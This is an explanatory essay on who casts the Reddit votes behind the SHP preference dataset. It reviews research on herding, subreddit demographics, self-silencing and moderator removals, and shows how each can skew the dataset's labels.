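A survey of ordinary users would barely detect this, because most respondents would come from the balanced nine-tenths. A survey aimed at voters would therefore need to include enough of the most active ones, or weight each person's answers by the number of votes they cast. The same calculation works for age, education, politics or country.

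### Why early votes count for more

An early vote can change a comment's score by more than one point, because later voters can see the score and may be influenced by it. This influence is called herding. It is hard to detect by watching popular comments gain more upvotes, because good comments would do that even if every voter judged alone. Experimenters therefore add votes at random, so that the groups being compared have the same quality on average.

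In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor added single artificial votes to comments on a social news site similar to Reddit but smaller. An upvote raised a comment's final score by 25% on average, while a downvote had little lasting effect, apparently because other users corrected it.

In *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces*, Glenski, Johnston and Weninger (2015) ran a comparable experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program found the newest post on the site and randomly assigned it an upvote, a downvote or no vote. The program cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the post's final score, and the researchers subtracted the artificial vote before comparing the groups.

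Across 93,019 Reddit posts, one upvote raised the final score by 11.02% on average and one downvote lowered it by 5.15%. These averages need care because half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less while a few reached the thousands. The upvote left the median unchanged. The differences between the average scores became statistically significant once the researchers removed the top 1% of posts. Tests on the whole distribution also found a difference, so the result doesn't depend on removing those posts.

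The upvote had its largest effect on the chance of a very high score. Posts that received it were 7.9% more likely than untreated posts to reach 1,000 and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. These are relative increases on small probabilities, but they matter for SHP because its builders began with each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts, in the score range where one early vote made the largest difference.

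The two experiments also help to separate the effect of a visible score from the effect of position. On Reddit, an upvote raises a post's score and moves it up the page, where more people see it. In the browsing logs from 2015–16, Glenski and colleagues found that users were about four times as likely to interact with the top post as with the tenth. Position could therefore produce much of the Reddit effect even if nobody looked at the score. The site that Muchnik and colleagues used ranked items only by time, so an added vote couldn't move a comment. The 25% increase there is therefore better evidence that seeing the score influences people.

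The effect of downvotes is unsettled. Muchnik and colleagues found almost none, whereas Glenski and colleagues later found a negative effect on Reddit and call the reason for the difference unclear. Ranking could explain it, since Reddit shows a downvoted post to fewer readers, so fewer might correct its score.

Suppose a post would have finished with a score of 100. If it gets one extra upvote near the start and the 11% average effect applies, it gains that person's point and about 11 more from other people. The early voter has added about 12 points, whereas the last person to vote adds one. Voters therefore don't have equal influence on the score, even though each gets one vote.

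Votes cast after an hour had almost as much effect as votes cast immediately, which surprised the researchers. The experiment didn't test longer delays, so it doesn't show when the advantage of voting early fades.

The browsing logs suggest that few people look at posts this early. Users changed the default order in only 3% of page loads, and 68% of those changes were to show the newest posts first, so users chose that order in about 2% of page loads. People can come across new posts in other ways, but those who deliberately look for them probably cast many of the first votes. If their tastes differ from other voters', herding amplifies the difference.

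SHP's timing rule only partly deals with this. It drops pairs in which the winning comment was posted first, but the later comment could still have won because its first reader happened to like it. Suppose two comments would otherwise score 20 and 21. An 11% lift to the lower score raises it to about 22 and reverses the label. The same lift couldn't reverse a pair scored 20 to 40, so keeping only pairs with a large score ratio should remove many accidental winners. Some would remain, because 11% is an average, and a few posts may have gained far more.

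In the experiments, the extra points didn't reflect anyone's preference, because a random number generator chose the posts. Ordinary early votes come from people with opinions, so herding can amplify real preferences as well as chance differences. Herding may be stronger where few people vote. Glenski and colleagues estimated that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on the items they view, though they say their data don't show this directly. They suggest that the shortage of votes may help explain why a single vote has so much effect.

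### The missing survey of voters

None of these studies links a Reddit voter's age, gender, education or country to the votes that person cast. Pew asks Americans about themselves and whether they use Reddit, but doesn't observe their votes. The browser extension recorded votes, but the researchers removed identifying details and did not collect internet addresses or comments, to protect the volunteers. The public histories used in *Cura* attach each vote to a username, but it is hard to tell who someone is from a username.

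A 2026 survey on self-silencing (withholding an opinion because one believes the community disagrees with it) tested whether demographics were related to upvoting. Researchers would still have to match survey answers to actual votes, because few users could accurately say how many comments they upvoted last month, let alone which ones.

Researchers could combine the existing methods by asking a random sample of account holders about themselves and, with their consent, recording their votes for several months. They would need to oversample the most active voters and cover phone apps as well as browsers. Reddit is in the best position to do this because it already holds the votes and can contact the account holders. Even then, the results would describe today's voters, and the people who cast the votes in SHP before 2023 may have closed their accounts or stopped voting.

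There is good evidence that voters are a small and unrepresentative part of Reddit's audience, but until someone runs such a study, the evidence about which groups are overrepresented will remain much weaker. Calling the labels "male" or "young" based on audience surveys assumes that men and women, or younger and older users, vote at about the same rate.

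## How does the choice of subreddits choose the voters?

Reddit-wide audience figures describe a dataset's voters only if the dataset draws on all of Reddit. GPT-2's dataset came close, because it could include links from any subreddit. SHP uses comments from 18 subreddits, so it reflects only the people who vote in those subreddits, and each subreddit's voters count in proportion to the number of preference pairs it supplies.

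The choice of forums can easily matter more than the platform average. Suppose a dataset draws on an engineering forum, where men cast 85% of the votes, and a baking forum, where they cast 25%. If each supplies half of the pairs, men account for 55% of the voting behind the dataset, close to their share of Reddit's American audience in 2026. If the engineering forum instead supplies four pairs in five, men's share rises to 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 25 = 73%, even though the voters in each forum are the same. That is above the 67% that Pew found among Reddit's users in 2016.

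### SHP's 18 forums

Stanford's dataset card lists four criteria for choosing a subreddit: it had to be large, its posts had to ask questions, its members had to value helpful answers, and its comments had to have some objective basis instead of resting entirely on personal experience. r/askscience met the last criterion and r/AskAmericans did not. The builders also looked for good moderation and rules against harassment and bigotry. None of these criteria concerns who the members are, and the builders note that they had no demographic information for individual subreddits.

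Six of the 18 forums supply 70% of the pairs:

| Subreddit | Pairs | Share of SHP |
|---|---|---|
| r/AskEngineers | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| r/AskCulinary | 50,367 | 13.1% |
| r/AskBaking | 47,647 | 12.4% |
| r/changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| r/AskAcademia | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| r/AskScienceFiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
| The other 12 together | 114,817 | 29.8% |

A quarter of the pairs in SHP are about cooking and baking. The medical forum r/AskDocs supplies 1.9% of the pairs and r/AskSocialScience 0.8%. The engineers' forum supplies about 21 times as many pairs as r/AskSocialScience, so its votes carry more weight in the dataset. Some surprising forums also met the objectivity criterion, including r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, and r/AskScienceFiction, where people answer questions about fictional worlds.

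These proportions follow largely from how many people answer a typical question, not from a decision by the dataset's builders. A post with n eligible comments can produce up to n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five comments give at most 10 pairs and 20 comments give at most 190. A forum with four times as many answers per question can therefore have 19 times the weight. Forums with strict standards get less weight; r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect answers to cite sources, supplies 3,541 pairs, fewer than r/AskVet. Following Stanford's advice to limit the number of pairs per post also changes the mix of voters, since the limit removes the most pairs from the forums with the longest discussions.

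The dataset starts from each forum's 1,000 highest-scoring posts, which narrows the selection again. An ordinary question about a sunken cake may get a good answer and only three votes. A post scores much higher when it also interests people who don't need the answer. For example, the card's sample record from r/AskCulinary comes from someone who wants to separate raspberries into individual seeds and has been working through ten pounds of them with tweezers. Popular posts also reach people outside the forum, so some voters on a popular cooking question may rarely cook.

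The search for similar posts only partly offsets this. It could have added 25,000 posts per subreddit (25 results for each of 1,000 posts), but the builders ended up with at most 7,500 in total. Most of the results must have been repeats or missing, which suggests that the searches kept returning posts on the same popular subjects.

### Placing a forum by its members' other interests

Researchers can learn something about a forum's members without surveying them, by looking at where else they comment. Waller and Anderson (2020) used this idea in *Quantifying social organization and political polarization in online platforms* to place 10,006 subreddits on scales for age, gender and American party politics. *Nature* published the work in 2021. They analyzed 5.1 billion comments by 34.7 million accounts, from 2005 to the end of 2018, using only who commented where, not the text of the comments.

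It begins with how far a user favours a community. If n(c,u) is the number of comments by user u in community c, n(c) and n(u) are the totals for the community and the user, and N is the total for Reddit, then

PMI(c,u) = log( n(c,u) × N / (n(c) × n(u)) ).

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. If a forum receives 1% of all Reddit comments, a user with 200 comments and no particular interest in the forum would leave about two of them there. If the user left 20 there instead, the ratio inside the logarithm is 10.

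Waller and Anderson then trained a model that gives every community a list of 150 numbers, so that two communities get similar lists when the same people are unusually active in both. The model approximates the PMI calculation but also picks up indirect connections. Forums about trucks and golf could get similar lists because each shares users with r/AskMen, even if no one comments in both forums.

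To find a direction for gender, the researchers took two communities that are alike except for gender, r/AskMen and r/AskWomen, and subtracted one list from the other. For age they used r/teenagers and r/RedditForGrownups, and for politics r/democrats and r/Conservative. One pair might differ in accidental ways, so a program found the nine other pairs whose differences were most similar to the first. For age, according to Waller and Anderson, in *Quantifying social media's social structure*, these included r/teenrelationships and r/relationship_advice. The average of the ten differences is the scale, and a community's score on it is proportional to

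(average similarity to the ten communities at one end) − (average similarity to the ten at the other end).

A forum whose members are equally active at both ends scores zero.

These scores agree well with outside evidence. For subreddits about occupations, such as r/pharmacy and r/Carpentry, the gender score correlated at 0.89 with the share of women in that job in a national survey. University subreddits scored much younger than those of the cities around them. The political scores of city subreddits had a weaker correlation, about 0.4, with the 2016 presidential vote.

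Parts of Reddit differ greatly in their associations with gender and age. Among communities about personal matters, 77% fall in the most feminine fifth of Reddit, compared with the 20% expected if they had no particular association with gender. Programming communities lean the other way, with 36% in the most masculine fifth, and half of them are in the oldest fifth. SHP's rule against forums based entirely on personal experience probably excluded many of the communities with the strongest feminine associations. It is unclear how far the baking and cooking forums make up for that, because the researchers found one group of hobby communities with a strong masculine lean and another with a strong feminine lean.

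Waller and Anderson stress that the scores measure "social associations, not individual characteristics". Each score ranks a forum against other forums but doesn't give the percentage of women in it, and the check against occupations supports only that ranking. A pharmacy forum can have a larger share of women than a carpentry forum and still have a male majority, especially if men are overrepresented across the site. It is also unsafe to guess one trait from another. Communities associated with older people lean left on Reddit, whereas older American voters favoured Trump in 2016.

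The data also describe commenters, who may differ from voters, and they stop four years before SHP does. When people use a separate "throwaway" account for sensitive subjects, the data can't link those subjects to their other interests, which could distort the scores of forums such as r/legaladvice. Even so, someone could look up SHP's forums in the researchers' public plot and average their scores, weighted by number of pairs. This would show whether SHP leans more masculine or older than Reddit at large, without a survey of voters.

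### A forum with more women than men?

r/AmItheAsshole is the best-known candidate for an exception to Reddit's male skew. People describe a conflict in their lives and ask whether they were in the wrong, and others reply with a verdict such as NTA ("not the asshole") or YTA ("you're the asshole"). Diggit Magazine's *r/AmItheAsshole* explains that a bot goes through the comments after 18 hours and labels the thread with the most popular verdict.

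Researchers have built several collections of moral judgments from these replies. One of them, Scruples, contains 625,000 judgments on 32,000 dilemmas, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026). The forum isn't part of SHP, and a verdict in a comment is more informative than an upvote, but the same question arises of whose judgments the data record.

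In August 2019 a journalist surveyed the forum with help from its moderators, and more than 15,000 people responded. VICE's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides* reports that 63% of them identified as female and 77% were aged 18 to 34. About three-quarters placed themselves on the left, over 80% were White, and 68% lived in North America. So even if the forum is an exception on gender, it isn't representative of the general public, especially worldwide.

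The respondents were about 1.5% of the forum's users and had chosen to take part. Sampling error is negligible with 15,000 people, so the worry is that women were more willing to answer. If the true share of women was p, and everyone else was a man, then women must have responded

(0.63 / 0.37) / (p / (1 − p))

times as often as men to produce the survey's result. For a forum that was really half female, the answer is 1.7. That is plausible, since women tend to complete surveys more often and one moderator thought that the angry teenage boys he dealt with were less likely to respond. For a forum that was only 33% female, like Reddit's American audience in 2016, women would have had to respond about 3.5 times as often, which is hard to believe. The survey is therefore good evidence that r/AmItheAsshole had a larger share of women than Reddit did in 2016, and weak evidence that women were the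 majority. VICE is similarly cautious about the 63%.

Only some subscribers write verdicts. Just over half of the respondents had never posted or commented, and only 3.6% commented frequently. Those who never comment can still upvote a verdict, but they contribute nothing to a dataset made from the comments. The people who like judging in public may also have different values from the rest. Respondents who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity were more likely to say they enjoyed passing judgment publicly. This correlation wasn't adjusted for age or anything else, so it's only weak evidence that the verdicts come from a less typical group than the readership.

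The forum had 1.2 million subscribers when VICE published the results. Morris (2022) reported in Fortune that it had become Reddit's most popular community by 2022. We can't learn much from a 2019 survey about the people who joined later.

A forum's gender balance could change the verdict in a close case but not in most. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender. If the effect is equal for men and women, it cancels out in a balanced forum. If 63% of commenters were women, female posters would gain an advantage of (0.63 − 0.37) × 3.18, or about 0.8 points. The effect rises to 5.4 points when the commenter shares the poster's gender and the other person in the story doesn't, which would raise the advantage to about 1.4 points in those disputes.

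An effect this small fits the rest of the evidence reasonably well. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that commenters judged self-described men to be at fault more often than women. But the difference may arise because men and women write in about different conflicts or behave differently in them, and a later paper is titled *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024). The calculation above covers only favouritism towards one's own gender. If men and women also disagree about what counts as bad behaviour, whoever did it, a change in the gender balance of commenters would affect verdicts in ways the calculation misses.

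No comparable survey of r/changemyview seems to exist. This is a larger gap for SHP, because more than a tenth of its pairs come from that forum, where people often argue about politics and morality. Voters' backgrounds are likely to matter more on those subjects than on bread. The survey of r/AmItheAsshole can't fill the gap, even though both forums deal in moral argument, because it covers a forum that attracts people who enjoy stories about families and weddings rather than the people who enjoy debate and are drawn to r/changemyview.

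### The same people, different rewards

These figures all concern demographic skew, a difference in traits such as age, gender or country. Forums also differ in what their members reward, which can be called subcultural skew. The two can vary separately, since the same person may upvote a joke in r/funny and downvote it in r/legaladvice. Enough people use several subreddits for this to matter. Waller and Anderson found that 53% of commenters had used more than one subreddit, and the average commenter had used 9.6.

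In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) looked for these differences in 16,000 highly upvoted comments from 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022. They asked GPT-4o for up to three keywords explaining why each comment had done well. Humour appeared in every subreddit in 2016 and, in 2022, in every subreddit except r/legaladvice, which supplies 6% of SHP's pairs. Most other values appeared in fewer subreddits. Advice, for example, was missing from the keywords for r/depression, whose rules discourage it.

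These keywords warrant some caution. Human checkers agreed with the model on 77% of them, and the model was given only successful comments. If half of all comments on Reddit contain a joke, half of the successful ones would too, even if voters didn't care about jokes.

Another part of the study avoids this problem by comparing high-scoring comments with low-scoring ones. The researchers rated how supportive, agreeable and polite each comment was and combined the ratings into one scale. In r/science in 2016, comments at the top of this scale had more than five times the odds of a high score as those at the bottom. Among subreddits with a statistically significant relationship, more supportive, agreeable and polite comments did worse in 76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022. A model trained on votes could therefore learn to be warmer or cooler depending on which forums the builder picked. Goyal and colleagues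 didn't have the voters' demographics, though, so the study can't show how much of the variation would remain between forums with similar members.

Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022), in *What Makes Online Communities 'Better'*, surveyed 2,769 Reddit users from 2,151 subreddits about nine things a community might value, including trustworthy information, safety, diversity and high-quality content. News communities ranked trust 2.62 points higher than meme communities did, on a scale where the largest possible difference was eight points. The researchers tried to explain such differences with maps of overlapping membership, including an earlier one by Waller and Anderson. They report in a footnote that these maps "did not explain significant variation in values", so knowing which other subreddits a community's members used was little help in predicting what they wanted from that community.

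That weakly supports treating the two kinds of skew separately. Most subreddits had too few respondents for a reliable average, and only 404 had even three, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The researchers recruited people through Reddit advertisements, private messages and a forum for survey volunteers, so the respondents chose to take part and may not be typical members. The public version of the data, described in Behavioral Data Science Lab's *Reddit Community Values Surveys*, includes how much each person uses Reddit but not their age, gender or country, so other researchers can't use it to compare communities whose members are similar in those respects.

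The questions were also about what a community should be like, and people don't always vote accordingly. Someone may rank trust first and still upvote a funny answer over a well-sourced one. Members of a community also disagree with each other, and Weld and colleagues found the most disagreement over safety. Neither a forum's average nor a comment's score shows such disagreement.

If a forum's voters are mostly men because few women visit, giving more weight to women's votes could help, provided the dataset builder could identify them. It would help much less if the women in the forum had learned to reward the same things as the men. The builder would then need a different forum to capture different preferences.

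### Topic or taste?

A model trained on SHP predicts preferences better in some subreddits than in others. Stanford's researchers fine-tuned a language model, FLAN-T5-xl, on pairs from all 18 subreddits. It picked the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time overall, and between 65% and 80% of the time in individual subreddits. The researchers warn that a model trained on one subreddit, such as r/AskCulinary, will do poorly on an unrelated one, such as r/AskCarGuys. The card doesn't give an accuracy for that example.

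A model trained on cooking questions has learned little about cars, which could explain this more simply than a difference in preferences between cooks and car owners. The model can't identify the helpful answer when that depends on whether a noise at low speed suggests worn brakes or a loose heat shield, even if both forums reward the same kind of helpfulness. The range from 65% to 80% also has more than one possible explanation. Voters in one forum may have more consistent tastes, or its pairs may have wider score gaps, which makes them easier to predict.

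A better test would compare two subreddits already in SHP, r/askscience and r/explainlikeimfive. They share many subjects, but r/explainlikeimfive is for explanations that a layperson can follow. If a model trained on one did nearly as well on the other, differences in topic would probably explain most of the poor transfer between cooking and cars. A sharp fall in accuracy would suggest that the two sets of voters want different answers to much the same questions. The test would need pairs matched for score ratio and comment length, so that one forum's labels weren't easier to predict from the start.

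Repeating the cooking-to-cars test with a much stronger model would also help. FLAN-T5-xl has three billion parameters and dates from 2022, and current models contain a good deal of information about brakes. That information should close a gap caused by topic but not one caused by taste, because facts about cars don't reveal whether car owners prefer a blunt answer or a friendly one. Until someone publishes such results, Stanford's warning is better evidence of missing knowledge than of different tastes, and the case for subcultural skew rests mainly on Goyal and colleagues' comparison of high- and low-scoring comments.

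## How do moderation and community norms change what is voted on?

Users can vote only on comments that someone has posted and moderators have left up. If a comment has a low score, people at least had a chance to read and reject it, but an opinion that nobody posted has no score. In a dataset of votes, it looks the same as an opinion that nobody holds. The same voters can therefore produce different labels depending on a forum's moderators and its community norms, the written and unwritten expectations about what members may say.

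### Opinions that nobody posts

Every post on r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, has to link to a news article. In *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026) classed 74.4% of those links as liberal, but only 58.6% of the forum's active members.

The figure for links comes from 50,000 posts made in 2022 and 2023, 59% of which linked to an outlet with a published bias rating. The figure for members comes from 218 people on Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. The 16-point gap could have causes other than conservatives keeping quiet. A few busy liberals could post most of the links, moderators could remove more of the conservative ones, or a conservative might link to a newspaper that the raters class as liberal.

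Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked people what they hold back, to test Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann's theory of the spiral of silence. According to the theory, people who think they are outnumbered keep quiet for fear of isolation. Their silence makes their opinion look rarer than it is, so more people who share it keep quiet too.

Existing posts can't show what people decided not to post, so the researchers had GPT-4 propose controversial topics for r/politics and r/worldnews, with two opposing views on each. They discarded unsuitable topics with help from active members and used 11 of the rest, including abortion rights, voter ID laws and military spending. As a further check, they mixed each topic with four from real discussions and asked members which of the five was least likely to appear in the forum. Members picked the generated topic 18.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected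 from guessing.

Survey participants chose the view they agreed with and estimated how much most members of the subreddit agreed with it. They then imagined a post on the topic where nobody had yet raised that view, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to raise it. A view counted as a minority view if the participant thought most members were neutral or disagreed, whether or not that was true. The researchers dropped any view that the participant thought the subreddit shouldn't allow.

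The remaining 439 responses came from 58 people in 12 political subreddits. Participants would have withheld 72.1% of the views they believed to be in the minority, if a neutral answer counts as withholding. They were likely to post 52.8% of the views they believed to be in the majority. (The paper also gives this figure as 47.2%, but 52.8% fits better with its finding that people were about twice as likely to post majority views as minority ones.) They would therefore have withheld nearly half of their majority views too, so believing a view was in the minority was associated with an increase in withholding of about 25 percentage points.

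The effect varied by topic and forum. On affirmative action, participants were about four times as likely to post majority views as minority ones, while on drone warfare they were slightly more willing to post minority views. In r/politics, average willingness fell from 3.15 for majority views to 1.68 for minority views; in r/conservative it fell only from 3.98 to 3.10. But only about 110 of the 439 responses concerned minority views, so the figure for any single topic or forum comes from a handful of answers.

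Upvoting is anonymous, so it should be easier than posting. Participants were likely to upvote 83.0% of majority views and 65.4% of minority views if someone else posted them. The researchers hadn't registered this analysis before collecting the data, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07) in the full model, which accounts for differences between people and subreddits. The difference might be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for a difference in posting.

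If people upvote less when they know they are outnumbered, votes exaggerate majorities. Suppose 60 readers agree with one comment and 40 with another, and the 40 know they are in the minority. At the survey's rates, the comments get about 50 and 26 upvotes, so a lead of 1.5 to 1 in opinion becomes 1.9 to 1 in upvotes. Upvoting still gives quiet people some say if someone else posts their view first, since participants would have upvoted 53.3% of the minority views that they wouldn't post themselves.

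Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in upvoting by gender, race or party, but with only 58 participants, they could easily have missed one. They estimated that men's average was 0.12 points lower than women's on the seven-point scale, with a standard error of 0.40, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The study therefore can't rule out a gender difference as large as the gap it found between majority and minority views, which was 0.7 points.

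These are also statements about hypothetical posts, from paid American participants recruited in roughly equal numbers from both parties. Most of SHP's pairs come from forums about subjects like engineering and baking, where fewer people may fear disapproval. The closest match is r/changemyview, which appears in both SHP and the survey. It was one of only two subreddits where some participants were more willing to post an opinion that would put them in the minority, which makes sense for a forum that invites disagreement.

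### Comments that moderators remove

Moderators removed over 204 million Reddit posts in the first half of 2025, according to *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026). Zhao and colleagues counted 856,980 submissions from 2022 and 2023 across the 12 subreddits in the survey. The share that moderators removed ranged from 16.0% in r/conspiracy to 41.5% in r/changemyview.

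Removals of submissions (posts) determine which questions can enter SHP, but the dataset compares comments, and post removals are a poor guide to how many of those moderators remove. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) estimates that 6.25% of Reddit comments in 2016 broke norms against behaviour such as personal attacks and bigotry, and that moderators removed one in twenty of these. That is about 0.3% of all comments. For 2020–21, the estimates were 4.28% and one in ten, or about 0.4% of all comments. Moderators also remove comments for being off-topic, frivolous or poorly sourced, so the total share removed is higher, especially in strict forums.

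Removals might also affect what people are willing to write. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap in willingness to post between people with majority and minority views was 0.31 points wider for each standard deviation increase in a subreddit's removal rate (p = 0.03). They had expected active moderation to make people with minority views feel safer. People may fear that moderators will remove their comments too, or heavy removal may be a sign that moderators dislike dissent.

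The evidence for this link weakened when the analysis changed. The p-value rose to 0.059 with a different definition of a minority view, and to 0.11 with a model better suited to ratings from 1 to 7. In another check, the gap also widened where each moderator had more subscribers. The researchers took this as support for the link, but more subscribers per moderator should mean lighter moderation, so the result seems to contradict it. Of the two forums where some people preferred to post minority views, r/changemyview and r/conspiracy, one had the highest removal rate and the other had the lowest. With only 12 subreddits, the survey can't establish that removals cause silence.

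In *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018) saved comments as they were posted on Reddit between May 2016 and March 2017, then checked a day later which ones moderators had removed. They kept 2.8 million removed comments from 100 subreddits and trained a classifier for each subreddit to predict its moderators' decisions from the text. They then ran every classifier on every removed comment to estimate, for example, whether r/science moderators would have removed a comment from r/nba.

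The researchers examined comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers would have removed and found eight norms that applied almost everywhere. These norms prohibited racist and homophobic hate speech, misogynistic slurs, personal attacks and pornographic links, but also criticism of moderators and views on Donald Trump that clashed with the subreddit's own. Another 21 norms applied in groups of subreddits, and 15 were specific to individual subreddits.

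Several of the narrower norms affect SHP. r/AskHistorians, r/changemyview and r/legaladvice belong to a group of 22 subreddits, most of them heavily moderated, where moderators remove jokes, personal reactions and small talk. r/askscience wasn't in any group, but its moderators remove personal anecdotes and theories half-remembered from high school. Goyal and colleagues found that r/legaladvice was the only subreddit in their 2022 sample where humour didn't help explain successful comments. Its voters may like jokes as much as other people do, but rarely get to upvote them because moderators remove them.

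The list of norms is less certain than the list of removed comments. The classifiers were only moderately accurate, with an average F1 score, which accounts for both missed removals and false alarms, of 71.4%. Human reviewers couldn't identify the norm behind 32 of the 100 sets of comments they examined. A supposed norm against "excessive hedging" in 43 subreddits may reflect words the classifiers happened to pick up.

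Moderators also enforce shared norms unevenly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* lists misogynistic and vulgar comments among those moderators were least likely to remove, even though misogynistic slurs break one of the eight general norms. *Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* (2024) reports that the average community removed 102 items that didn't mention moderators for each one that did. This is only weak evidence that moderators don't target criticism of themselves, because the ratio would also be high if few people mentioned moderators to begin with.

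### Political removals

Huang, Choi and Wan (2024), in *Politically biased moderation drives echo chamber formation*, estimated Reddit users' political leanings from their language and networks, using a dataset of removed comments from 1.2 million users. They found that moderators were significantly more likely to remove comments that conflicted with their own politics. In a simulation, this bias made the forums more politically uniform.

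Dataconomy (2024) reports that the team examined more than 600 million comments. On a scale from 0 (staunch Republican) to 100 (staunch Democrat), the average user scored 58 and the average moderator 62. These averages are close, but the bias depends on how moderators treat people they disagree with, which could be severely biased in one forum and not at all in another. *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media* (Godfrey, 2024) quotes Huang as saying that biased moderation was "not limited to any one side".

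Ethical Psychology reprints the abstract of three studies in which supporters of causes such as gun rights or abortion rights moderated what appeared to be online forums. They removed more comments from the opposing side, even when those comments were courteous. People may be ruder in forums where most members oppose them, and moderators may be reacting to the rudeness, but experiments can rule out this explanation by controlling the comments.

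Nautilus reports that participants whose cause was central to their identity removed almost 30% of opposing comments and about 16% of comments they agreed with, while less committed participants removed about 20% of each. The participants weren't Reddit moderators, who apply written rules and answer to other moderators. But people who volunteer to run a political forum may well resemble the committed group, so the experiments make Huang and colleagues' result more believable.

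### When is a norm a bias?

Unequal removal rates alone don't prove bias, because one side may break the rules more often. Tech Policy Press makes this point about a study in *Nature*, which found that large platforms sanctioned supporters of Donald Trump more often than supporters of Joe Biden.

Two criteria in *Reasoning About Political Bias in Content Moderation*, a study of YouTube comments, help here. Independence requires equal removal rates for both sides:

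P(removed | view A) = P(removed | view B).

Separation requires equal rates only among comments that are alike in some respect that justifies removal, such as whether they contain insults:

P(removed | view A, insulting) = P(removed | view B, insulting), and likewise for comments without insults.

Suppose moderators remove 40% of comments that express a minority view and 20% of the others. This fails independence because the removal rates differ. It still passes separation if half of the minority comments and a quarter of the others contain insults, and moderators remove 80% of the insulting comments in each group and nothing else. The removal rates are then 0.5 × 80% = 40% and 0.25 × 80% = 20%, so the difference comes entirely from how often each group's comments contain insults.

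Separation does not test whether the rule itself is fair, however. A forum could ban praise of a particular politician and enforce the ban on everyone equally. A norm is a standard if people can comply with it by expressing the same opinion differently. On r/AskHistorians, for example, moderators expect sources, and a historian can usually cite some for either side of a dispute. An unsourced answer should be removed whichever side it takes. A norm against expressing a particular opinion of Trump is a bias, because people can comply only by changing their opinion or keeping quiet. A standard also becomes a bias when moderators apply it more strictly to their opponents.

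Even a fair sourcing standard affects some people more than others. For example, someone who knows about an event from relatives who lived through it may have nothing to cite. Whether that matters for a dataset depends on what its builders want to measure. The Stanford team wanted SHP to reflect helpfulness, and sourcing makes a history answer more reliable. If they had wanted to know which answers people enjoy, removing jokes would have distorted the measurement.

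### Counting the missing pairs

Silence and removal both reduce the number of preference pairs in which an opinion can appear. If m of n comments express a minority view, the share of possible pairs that include at least one of them is

1 − (n − m)(n − m − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

In an invented example, 100 people intend to comment and 20 of them hold a minority view. Half of the 20 decide not to post. Moderators then remove 40% of the minority comments and 20% of the others.

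| Stage | Minority comments | Other comments | Possible pairs with a minority comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 20 | 80 | 36% |
| Posted | 10 | 80 | 21% |
| Left up | 6 | 64 | 17% |

The minority view falls from 20% of the intended comments to 6 of 70, or about 9%. The share of possible pairs that include a minority comment falls from 36% to 17% before anyone votes. The result is the same whether the moderators were biased or enforced a standard fairly, because the formula depends only on how many comments remain.

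The assumption about self-silencing is close to the survey's finding that participants were about half as likely to post minority views as majority ones. The removal rates would suit only a very strict forum. With rates of 4% and 2% instead, the final share would be about 21%, almost the same as after self-silencing alone. In most forums, then, a minority view probably loses more pairs to self-silencing than to removal, at least on political subjects.

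SHP's minimum score can exclude more comments. A minority comment with 40 upvotes and 45 downvotes is left out of the dataset entirely, rather than included as the losing comment in a pair, even though nearly half of its voters liked it.

The people who still post a minority opinion may also be unusual. Noelle-Neumann described a "hard core" who speak up even when they are outnumbered. If they argue more stubbornly than the people who keep quiet, voters mostly see the opinion in a less persuasive form, and a low score may reflect the tone of its remaining advocates.

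### People who leave

Some dissenters stop taking part, so the forum loses their votes as well as their comments. Suppose 30 of a forum's 100 voters disagree with the majority and 10 of those 30 leave. The dissenters' share of voters falls from 30% to 22% (20 of 90), and any comment they would have supported has fewer potential upvotes.

Moderation can prevent some of these departures. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that people may leave a site after others abuse them there. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more willing to join a moderated political community than an unmoderated one. *Shaping Online Dialogue* (2023), a study of subreddit rules, found that restricting what users could post led to more interaction between them. Without moderators, a forum might keep the person who posts racist jokes and lose several people who are tired of them, and its votes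 would be no more representative than a moderated forum's.

Removals can also teach people the rules. Alsup describes research which found that users tended to break rules less often after moderators removed their posts. But Huang and colleagues found that people whose comments had been removed posted less about politics in the same forum. Both could be true, since someone who stops discussing politics has fewer chances to break a rule about it. *Towards Intersectional Moderation* (2023) describes the research on removals and community health as mixed. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling users why a comment was removed, because many who broke a rule assume that moderators disliked their opinion.

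Even politically neutral moderation could discourage a minority. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which moderators remove only toxic posts, which gives the remaining posts more exposure. Some creators in the majority benefit, but people in the minority may post less, even if they were never toxic. A likely reason is that greater exposure brings a minority creator more readers who dislike the creator's side. The model doesn't estimate how often this happens.

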